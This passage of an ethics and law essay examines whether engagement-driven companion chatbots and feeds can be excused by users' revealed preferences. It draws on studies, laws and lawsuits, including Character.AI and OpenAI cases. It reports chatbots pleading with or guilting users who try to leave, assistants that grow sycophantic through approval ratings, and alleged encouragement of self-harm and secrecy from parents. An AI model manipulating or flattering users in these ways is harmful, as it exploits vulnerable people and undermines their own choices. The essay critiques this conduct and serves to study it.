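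This doesn't prove that training produced the tactics. Although Chai published that rule, it had the lowest rate of the five apps that used the tactics. The researchers do not know whether the behaviour came from training, developers' instructions or something else. If training favoured these answers because they kept people from leaving, the answers probably meet the Pepp test for manipulation. If a developer asked for them, the company can't even say that it meant no harm. The most innocent explanation, that the model was imitating clingy characters in fiction, could excuse a company only until it learned what its app was doing.

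Participants weren't harmed by spending an extra minute and a half with an unfamiliar chatbot, but the experiment can't show how the same appeal affects someone who hears it every night from a companion they love. De Freitas suspects that it works better on attached users, who feel responsible for the companion as well as comforted by it, though no one has tested this yet.

In a further experiment, people who read the plea or the grabbing message said they were more likely to abandon the app than those who read a neutral goodbye. People who read that the chatbot had one more thing to say found it more manipulative than the neutral goodbye, but were no more likely to say they would leave. So competition may discourage the crudest tactics, as a defender might expect, but not the most effective one.

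### Are critics being paternalistic?

Defenders of companion apps often say that critics look down on lonely adults, and there is some truth in this. A critic who has plenty of company can easily call a chatbot a poor substitute for friends, but many users are choosing between the chatbot and being alone. De Freitas cites an experiment in which texting a randomly chosen human peer every day relieved loneliness better than texting a companion chatbot. That is a good argument for helping people to meet each other, but hardly a reason to take the app away from someone who has nobody to text. De Freitas argues that attachment to a companion chatbot can be beneficial, and that the task is to prevent the forms of dependence that spoil the benefits.

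The strength of the charge of paternalism depends on what the critic objects to. An app meets a need if it comforts someone who was already lonely and leaves the rest of their life much as it was. A critic who wants to stop a competent adult from using an app this way is paternalistic in the sense that Mill and Feinberg rejected.

An app deepens a need if it makes the person want the app more without doing them more good, or if it displaces people who might have helped. A critic of such an app can ask for measures that leave the choice with the user, such as an honest warning, an optional limit or a trial break. Feinberg's soft paternalism would allow at least these measures, because people can't choose well about an effect they don't know about. Forbidding an adult to keep using the app after a fair warning would be much harder to justify.

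An app obstructs exit if it works against a person who is trying to leave. The charge that critics are being paternalistic fails completely here, because they are asking the company to do what the user has just said they want. The company is overriding an adult's stated wish, so it can't defend itself by appealing to the user's freedom to choose.

### What the law now requires

New York's companion law has been in force since November 2025. It requires companies to remind users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. California's first companion law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It also required a suicide-prevention procedure, and a notice that the chatbot was not human if a reasonable person might mistake it for one. For users the company knew to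 be minors, it added reminders every three hours to take a break and measures against sexually explicit material.

Other states followed in 2026. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, count twelve states with such laws. Hawaii's is already in force, and nine more take effect in 2027, including those in Colorado, Georgia and Washington. The laws differ in detail, but most of their rules concern telling users that they are talking to AI, protecting minors, responding to crises and stopping chatbots from posing as licensed professionals.

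California went further in September 2026 with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. The law requires a company either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). The bills that Governor Gavin Newsom signed that month also limit chatbot sessions, according to Lecher (2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

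The notices help with consent, since nobody can accept a relationship with software while believing that it is a person. They do much less about dependence. Krook points out that users of Eliza, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, quickly became emotionally involved with it, which surprised Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who studied them. Krook also cites evidence that labels can increase people's trust in an AI system. The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative systems, but Krook doubts that it will prevent harm that builds up over months of seemingly trivial conversations. None of the American state laws' four main concerns deals directly with how an app may respond when an adult says goodbye.

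### A content adult, a dependent adult and a child

Three people open the same companion app every evening. Frank, a widower, chats to it for half an hour after supper and sees his friends as often as he did before he started using it. Leah, who is 31, now uses it for three hours a night but enjoys it less than she did at first. She has told her sister that she wants to cut down, but when she says good night, the character begs her to stay, and she does. Ella is 13 and calls her character her best friend.

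| Test | Frank | Leah | Ella |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the signal show what the person wants? | Yes, his habits match his considered wishes | Not reliably, since she wants to cut down | It shows what she enjoys, but she has had little chance to learn what she values |
| Did the system follow the signal without making it? | Largely, since he was lonely before he installed it | No, its pleas produce many of her late messages | Doubtful, since it may be shaping what she expects of a friend |
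| Is the influence free of manipulation? | Yes, if it is honest about being software and lets him go | No, it uses guilt to keep her there | Not if it uses the same pleas, which she is less able to resist |
| Has the person accepted the result? | Yes, for the ordinary risks | Only for the use she chose, not for the pleas | No, a child can't accept a risk of this kind |

In Frank's case, the defence works as a justification. That could change if he started turning down his friends' invitations, so the company should occasionally ask users like him how the rest of their lives are going. It shouldn't treat his affection for the character as a warning sign in itself.

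Leah sends the most messages, so a company that looked only at engagement would think she was its most satisfied customer. The company might be excused for missing her dependence at first, because a long session can mean that a user is enjoying the app. But it has a record of her saying good night and staying on, evening after evening. Counting how often people stay after saying goodbye would take almost no effort and wouldn't require the company to diagnose anyone. The company should immediately stop the pleas for every user and offer Leah the option to set a limit for the next day.

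Ella's case is not unusual. De Freitas cites a 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers in which 72 per cent had tried an AI companion and 13 per cent used one daily. A third had chosen an AI companion over a real person for a serious conversation. Some will have benefited, and 18 per cent had used one to practise social skills. Such benefits could justify offering teenagers a carefully limited product, but the company would have to show that the product was good for them, because a 13-year-old's return visits can't show that. Bereaved families have sued Character.AI and OpenAI over the deaths of young users. A company might plead that it took Ella for an adult, but Adam's Law largely removes that excuse in California by requiring a company that hasn't determined her age to protect her as a minor.

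## Who is to blame when the defence fails

If a judge finds one of the four premises false, the company can't rely on the defence, but the judge still has to decide who is to blame for the harm, and how much. In Nora's case, the blame could fall on the assistant, the company, the many other users whose ratings helped to train the model, or Nora herself.

### Blaming the software

In 2022 Jake Moffatt, a Canadian whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount later. This was wrong, and the airline refused to refund him. When Moffatt complained to a tribunal in British Columbia, Air Canada denied that it was liable for what the chatbot told him. The tribunal said this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which it called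 "a remarkable submission". In 2024 it ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

People normally deserve blame only if they controlled what they did, had some idea of what they were doing, and could understand and act on moral reasons. That is why we blame a burglar but not a fox that gets into a henhouse. Philosophers disagree about whether any AI system could meet the last condition. A language model can explain why it would be wrong to turn a woman against her brother, but it is much less clear that it understands the explanation in the way blame requires.

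A judge can leave that question open, because blaming one party doesn't excuse another. If a sales manager teaches a new recruit to lie to pensioners and pays him a bonus for each sale, both are to blame. Likewise, the company's blame is the same whether or not Nora's assistant can be blamed too. The people who designed a faulty brake can be blamed even though the brake can't. Helen Nissenbaum warned in 1996 that people were already using computers as scapegoats to avoid answering for their own decisions.

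In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias made a more serious argument. Machines that learn from experience can behave in ways their makers could neither predict nor control, so sometimes there may be nobody we can fairly hold responsible. This "responsibility gap", as he called it, is a real problem for single replies but much less of one for a model's general tendencies. A man who rewards his dog for snapping at strangers can't predict whom it will bite, but he can predict that it will bite someone. Similarly, a company that rewards approval can expect its model to become more agreeable, even if it can't predict what the model will tell Nora.

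### Control, foresight, benefit and prevention

A judge can compare the people involved by how much each of them controlled, what each could have foreseen, who gained, and who could have prevented the harm. Nora's case looks like this:

| | Control | Foresight | Benefit | Ability to prevent the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | She decided whether to answer her brother's calls | She knew that advice can be wrong, but not that her ratings were changing it | Comfort on bad evenings | She could have asked someone else |
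| The company | It chose to train on ratings and to give the assistant a memory | It could have learned the risk from published research | More use of its product | It could have tested for excessive agreement and corrected it for everyone |
| Other users who gave ratings | One small influence each | Almost none | None from Nora's conversations | None |

The columns are not equally important. Benefiting from a practice is not enough to make someone blameworthy, since a bakery isn't to blame whenever a customer chokes on its bread. But a company that profits from a risky practice has a stronger duty to look for harm and pay to repair it. Foresight includes what someone should have known as well as what they knew, because otherwise a company could protect itself by never asking about harm.

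The company's row may also cover two companies. Suppose a small counselling website licensed the model from its developer and added the memory itself. The website would be responsible for the memory and for offering the assistant to people in distress, while the developer would be responsible for the training. If the developer had found in tests that the model took users' sides too readily and had not disclosed it, the developer would take on some of the website's share of the blame, because the website could not easily have discovered the problem.

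### Does the user's part cancel the company's?

Companies often point out that the user took part. Nora did ask the questions, rate the answers and let the phone ring, and English courts once treated such facts as decisive. In *Butterfield v Forrester* (1809), a man repairing his house had laid a pole across part of a road in Derby. Another man, riding fast at dusk, hit it and was thrown off his horse. The rider was awarded no damages, because he would have seen the pole if he had taken ordinary care.

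The rule that careless claimants recovered nothing was harsh, and judges soon found a way round it. In *Davies v Mann* (1842), a man had left his donkey on a highway with its front feet tied together, and a wagon travelling too fast ran it over. The owner had been careless, but he still won because the driver could have avoided the donkey by taking reasonable care. Britain replaced the rule by statute in 1945, and California's Supreme Court replaced it in that state in 1975. Courts in both places now usually reduce the damages instead. If a jury assigns 30 per cent of the fault for a $10,000 loss to the injured person, that person recovers $7,000.

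The later rule is better morally as well as legally. Like the wagon driver, a company that can see a pattern across millions of conversations has a chance to avoid harm that a single careless user may not notice. The percentages can still mislead, because a court uses them to divide a sum of money. Blame needn't add up to 100 percent, since two men who push a car off a cliff together are each fully to blame.

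Sometimes the user's part in the harm fully excuses the company. Suppose a man planning to cheat his business partner tells an assistant that he is writing a crime novel, works round its refusals for an hour, and then uses its suggestions. The company has a full excuse if it had taken reasonable care against this kind of trick. An excuse is full only if the company could not have known about the problem, or could not have prevented it, even with reasonable care. An excuse is partial if reasonable care would have helped but something still makes the failure easier to forgive, such as a sincere attempt that fell short or a quick reversal like OpenAI's in April 2025. A company that knew what it was doing and carried on has neither kind of excuse.

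### A verdict on Nora's case

The defence fails for Nora's company, most clearly on consent. She asked for advice, and nobody told her that her approval would change it. The first premise also remains unproved, since nobody has asked her after a calm month what she had wanted. The company is therefore to blame for training its assistant on approval without checking what the assistant was learning.

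The company would have had a nearly full excuse in 2021, before researchers and OpenAI published their findings on sycophancy. A company that makes the same mistake today can truthfully say that it knew nothing about Nora, but that makes it only slightly less blameworthy than one that read her conversations and did nothing.

The company may also bear some responsibility for Nora's break with her brother. Replaying her conversations with an empty memory, and with a model that had not learned from thumbs ratings, would help to show how much. If those versions recommended a break just as often, the company took an unacceptable risk with its users but probably didn't cause the break. If they rarely recommended one, the company shares responsibility for it. If her brother turned out to be violent, leaving was the right decision, and the company was careless but didn't harm her.

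Nora is responsible for not answering the calls, and if her brother deserved better, she owes him an apology. She did nothing wrong by trusting advice that a company offered as honest, although she might have noticed that she kept rewording the question. None of this reduces what the company owes her, or what it owes her brother, since he never gave it any signal.

### A mirror or an editor

These moral verdicts are only loosely connected to legal ones. American companies have had two main legal protections for their feeds. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The First Amendment limits the government's power to regulate a company's own speech. A company therefore has reason to describe its feed as other people's material when a parent sues and as its own expression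 when a state tries to regulate it.

In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2024) considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large platforms could remove or demote posts. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But the majority explained that when Facebook or YouTube uses its own standards to decide which posts to show, it makes expressive choices, much as a newspaper editor does, and the First Amendment protects those choices. In a footnote, the majority said it was not addressing feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online", without any independent standards about content. A company that relies on the revealed-interest defence is describing almost exactly this kind of feed.

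Weeks later, a federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, applied this reasoning to a child's death in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). According to the mother's complaint, which the court had to accept as true at that stage, ten-year-old Nylah Anderson died after trying a "Blackout Challenge" that TikTok's algorithm had recommended to her in a video encouraging people to choke themselves until they passed out. The judges reasoned that if choosing and arranging other people's videos is the platform's own speech under the First Amendment, it must also be the platform's own speech under Section 230, which protects only information provided by others. They therefore allowed the claims about TikTok's recommendations to go ahead.

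The judges' conclusion depended on TikTok having promoted the video to the girl without any specific input from her. If she had searched for it, they wrote, TikTok might have looked more like a store of other people's material. A similar distinction, between a request and an inference, matters to the second premise.

Together, these cases make it hard for a company to claim both immunity and free speech protection, which the Federalist Society's *Let the Algorithm Speak?* describes as inversely related. A company that says its feed shows people only what they want has a better claim to immunity but a weaker claim to free speech. If it says instead that it acts as an editor, its free speech claim is stronger, but it may lose its immunity.

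A feed that reflects users' own interests can still be regulated. California's law SB 976 bars platforms from giving minors feeds based on their past behaviour unless a parent consents, and limits a minor's default feed to an hour a day. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta (2025)*, a federal appeals court mostly upheld a decision not to block the law. Meta, TikTok and YouTube tried again to have it blocked, and *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Judge Edward Davila turned them down on 5 August 2026. He wrote that a personalised feed is "merely a mirror" that reflects users' perceived interests. A platform promotes cat videos because an algorithm predicts that the user will watch them, not because the company's board likes cats.

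Davila accepted the companies' favourite description of the feed, as a "mirror", and used it against them. The word is reasonable for a feed that carries no message, but it is inaccurate if the feed changes what people see and want. The company whose rule counted a reply 27 times as much as a like expressed no opinion about cats, but it still decided what the feed would reward. A company can therefore express too little for the First Amendment to protect its feed and still deserve blame for how it designed that feed.

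Both sides of the bind also have gaps. A company that loses immunity because it acts as an editor can still win the case, since the plaintiff must prove negligence or a defective product, and the company may still raise the First Amendment against those claims. The Third Circuit acknowledged that its ruling might conflict with the earlier views of several other appeals courts, so a company sued elsewhere may keep its immunity. A feed can also combine editorial judgment with users' signals, removing some posts under the company's rules and ranking the rest by predicted clicks.

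Critics of these rulings disagree about where the courts went wrong. In a 2024 post on his blog, *Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit*, the law professor Eric Goldman points out that the Blackout Challenge is older than the internet, and argues that justice suffers when courts hold the wrong people liable. He is right that TikTok didn't invent the challenge, but that doesn't address who showed it to a ten-year-old. McBrien (2024), in *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning*, agrees with the result for claims about TikTok's own design but not with the court's reasoning. Masnick (2026), in *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment*, objects that Davila protects a platform's decision to block a post but not its decision to recommend one. A recommendation can be expressive, as a bookseller's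 is, but it is harder to see what a ranking expresses when nobody at the company has an opinion about the item.

### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

At the trial that ended on 25 March 2026, Zuckerberg defended the "basic assumption" that people use valuable things more. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley or KGM, had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that the jury awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million to punish the companies. It assigned 70 per cent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 per cent to YouTube, or $4.2 million and $1.8 million of the total. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

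The jurors found that both companies knew, or had reason to expect, that their platforms' design or operation was dangerous for minors, and that they had failed to give adequate warning. Because of Section 230, the jurors had to ignore the content of the posts and videos Kaley saw, so her lawyers concentrated on features such as endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. This focus fits the second premise well, because no child asks for an endless feed. A user's clicks may explain why one video followed another, but not why the company designed the feed to be endless.

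Meta blamed Kaley's troubled home life and said that none of her therapists had named social media as the cause. The jurors could accept much of this and still find against the company, since her lawyers had to prove only that its negligence was a substantial factor in her harm. Two of the 12 jurors consistently disagreed with the verdict, but only nine had to agree on each claim. The case concerned one person who started using social media very young, so we can infer little from it about an adult like Leah.

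Meta asked the trial judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that the plaintiff was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms (Law360, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). The argument has some basis, since people scroll to see content, but the jury had heard evidence that the way a platform delivers content can itself do harm. Judge Carolyn Kuhl denied the companies' motions in early June. Meta appealed the following month (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), and YouTube soon did the same (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). No decision on the appeals seems to have been published by early December, so the verdict could still be overturned.

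Other cases have had mixed results. A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury reached a verdict against Meta, with a penalty of $375 million. Meta said it would appeal that verdict too. The Associated Press' *Meta reaches $18B settlement with states over teen social media addiction* (2026) reports that Meta agreed in August to pay up to $18 billion and strengthen its protections for children. The agreement ended a different trial and settled the claims of nearly every state, but a settlement is not a court's finding that the company did wrong. Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports that a California appeals court refused to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims against social media companies. Users may therefore have a valid claim even when institutions that deal with the consequences, such as school districts, do not.

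### Chatbots in court

A chatbot company has more difficulty using Section 230 than a social media platform does, because its own system writes the replies. The immunity covers information from another "information content provider", which the statute defines as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating the information. The company's model wrote the reply telling Nora to cut off her brother, whereas Instagram's users write their own posts. Stan (2026) reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that courts have rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots.

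In the first prominent case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI in October 2024 after her son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide at 14. She alleged that the company had designed its characters to draw him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, partly on the ground that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She wrote that she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech. She also allowed Garcia to treat the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

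That decision determined only what Garcia could try to prove. In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google, which she had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families on undisclosed terms. As a result, no jury decided whether the design had contributed to the boy's death.

OpenAI took a different position in *Raine v. OpenAI*. The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian who died by suicide at 16 in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. In its answer to the lawsuit that November, OpenAI denied causing his death and argued that his misuse of the product had caused or contributed to any harm. It cited terms that required under-18s to have a parent's permission and prohibited users from using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. It also said that ChatGPT had told him to seek help more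 than 100 times.

The misuse argument is almost the opposite of the revealed-interest defence. A company that relies on revealed interest says the product worked as it should by giving the user what he wanted, while a company that pleads misuse says he should not have wanted it from this product. It would be hard to use both arguments about the same conversations. American courts generally expect manufacturers to allow for misuse they could reasonably foresee, just as a chairmaker should expect people to stand on chairs. A distressed teenager breaking a rule in the terms of service is easy to foresee. The 100 referrals are evidence of care, but they may also show that the product had repeatedly detected the danger, in which case a court will want to know what happened after each referral.

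The largest group of new cases came from state governments. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI, four months after Florida did. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse the company of calling its products safe without good grounds. The states also allege that it collected children's data without proper consent, and they cite its models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that it was manipulating users and building dependency. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encouraged minors to disclose personal information and sometimes discouraged them from telling their parents. These are allegations that the courts have yet to consider, as Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* stresses.

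The revealed-interest defence largely fails against a claim of false advertising, because users' ratings and return visits can't show whether a company told the truth about its product. If the states prove that OpenAI's assurances were false, they would also weaken the fourth premise, because people who relied on those assurances did not know what they were accepting.

OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and continues to improve them (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). It added that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average. These figures are relevant to how common harm might be, but they don't refute the allegations. A boy who does his homework with ChatGPT may also tell it that he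 wants to die, and an average of under 15 minutes is compatible with a small group spending hours a day on it.

No court appears to have held a company liable for harming a user through its chatbot's conversations. The tribunal in Moffatt's case held an airline liable for its chatbot's mistake about fares, which is a much simpler matter. Cases about harmful conversations are new and some have settled, which explains the lack of a judgment as much as the strength of the companies' arguments does.

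### The European bans

The European Union bans certain AI systems instead of waiting for someone to sue. Two of the bans in Article 5 of its AI Act, which have applied since February 2025, bear directly on the defence.

The first ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies when a technique's objective or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The harm may fall on another person, so harm to Nora's brother would count.

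The second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Here too, distorting behaviour may be the objective or the effect, and the conduct must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. This ban doesn't require a manipulative technique, so an open appeal to a child's loyalty could be enough.

The words "or the effect" rule out the easiest reply, that nobody meant it. The Act's preamble confirms that the provider need not have intended the harm, and that the harm can build up over time. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 go further and recognise that a system may learn to manipulate people in training, for instance by exploiting human feedback, even if nobody intended it. Williams and colleagues saw this happen when their model learned to encourage susceptible users.

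But the bans are narrower than they sound. The first still contains the word "purposefully", so a company can argue that behaviour its model learned by accident is not a purposeful technique. The requirement that the person made a decision they would not otherwise have made raises the same question as the second premise and is as hard to prove. The harm must also be significant, so most wasted evenings would not count. The second ban protects Ella, who is 13, much more clearly than Leah, because its list of vulnerabilities does not include loneliness or heartbreak. Severe and lasting depression may qualify as a disability, however. A company that breaks either ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

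### What a company should be able to show

Courts and regulators in different places will reach different answers, but they will need the same facts, which the company usually holds. It is therefore reasonable to expect a company to produce evidence like the following before relying on the defence.

| What to show | Evidence that counts | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Results by subgroup | Separate figures for heavy users, young users and people in distress | An average over all users |
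| Later regret | Answers from a random sample weeks afterwards, including people who have left | Star ratings and return visits |
| Tests of alternative objectives | A trial of at least one other training goal, with its costs | A claim that approval was the best signal available |
| Action on known harm | Dated records of each warning and what the company did next | A list of safety features |

Suppose a company surveys 10,000 users and 400 of them, or 4 per cent, regret how they used its assistant. Of the 500 who use it mostly after midnight, 200, or 40 per cent, have regrets. Among the other 9,500, the rate is about 2 per cent. Half of the users with regrets therefore belong to a group that makes up a twentieth of those surveyed. A company that reported only the average would hide this difference, and might overlook it too.

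Tests of alternative objectives are the most revealing evidence and probably the rarest. Suppose the company trains one version of its assistant on thumbs ratings and another on whether people say a month later that the advice helped. The second version lowers usage by 2 per cent and halves regret. If the company keeps the first, it may have a legitimate reason, such as the cost of the surveys. But it can't say that it only followed its users, because both versions follow users' signals and the company chose between them.

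Records of known harm show when a company could no longer use ignorance as an excuse. A company that learned in March that its companion app pleaded with people who tried to leave, and stopped this in April, is in a much better position than one that was still discussing the problem the following winter.

Defenders can object that this rewards the wrong companies. Meta surveyed its unhappy teenagers and then had to answer for what it found, while a competitor that never asked has no embarrassing documents. The danger is real, but a judge can reduce it by excusing a company more fully if it investigated honestly and acted promptly, and by treating a decision not to look as evidence of recklessness. The demands should also vary with the stakes. Two students who build a film recommender needn't survey 10,000 people, since little can go wrong and their users can easily report problems. A company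 that advises millions of people about their families should expect to survey at least 10,000.
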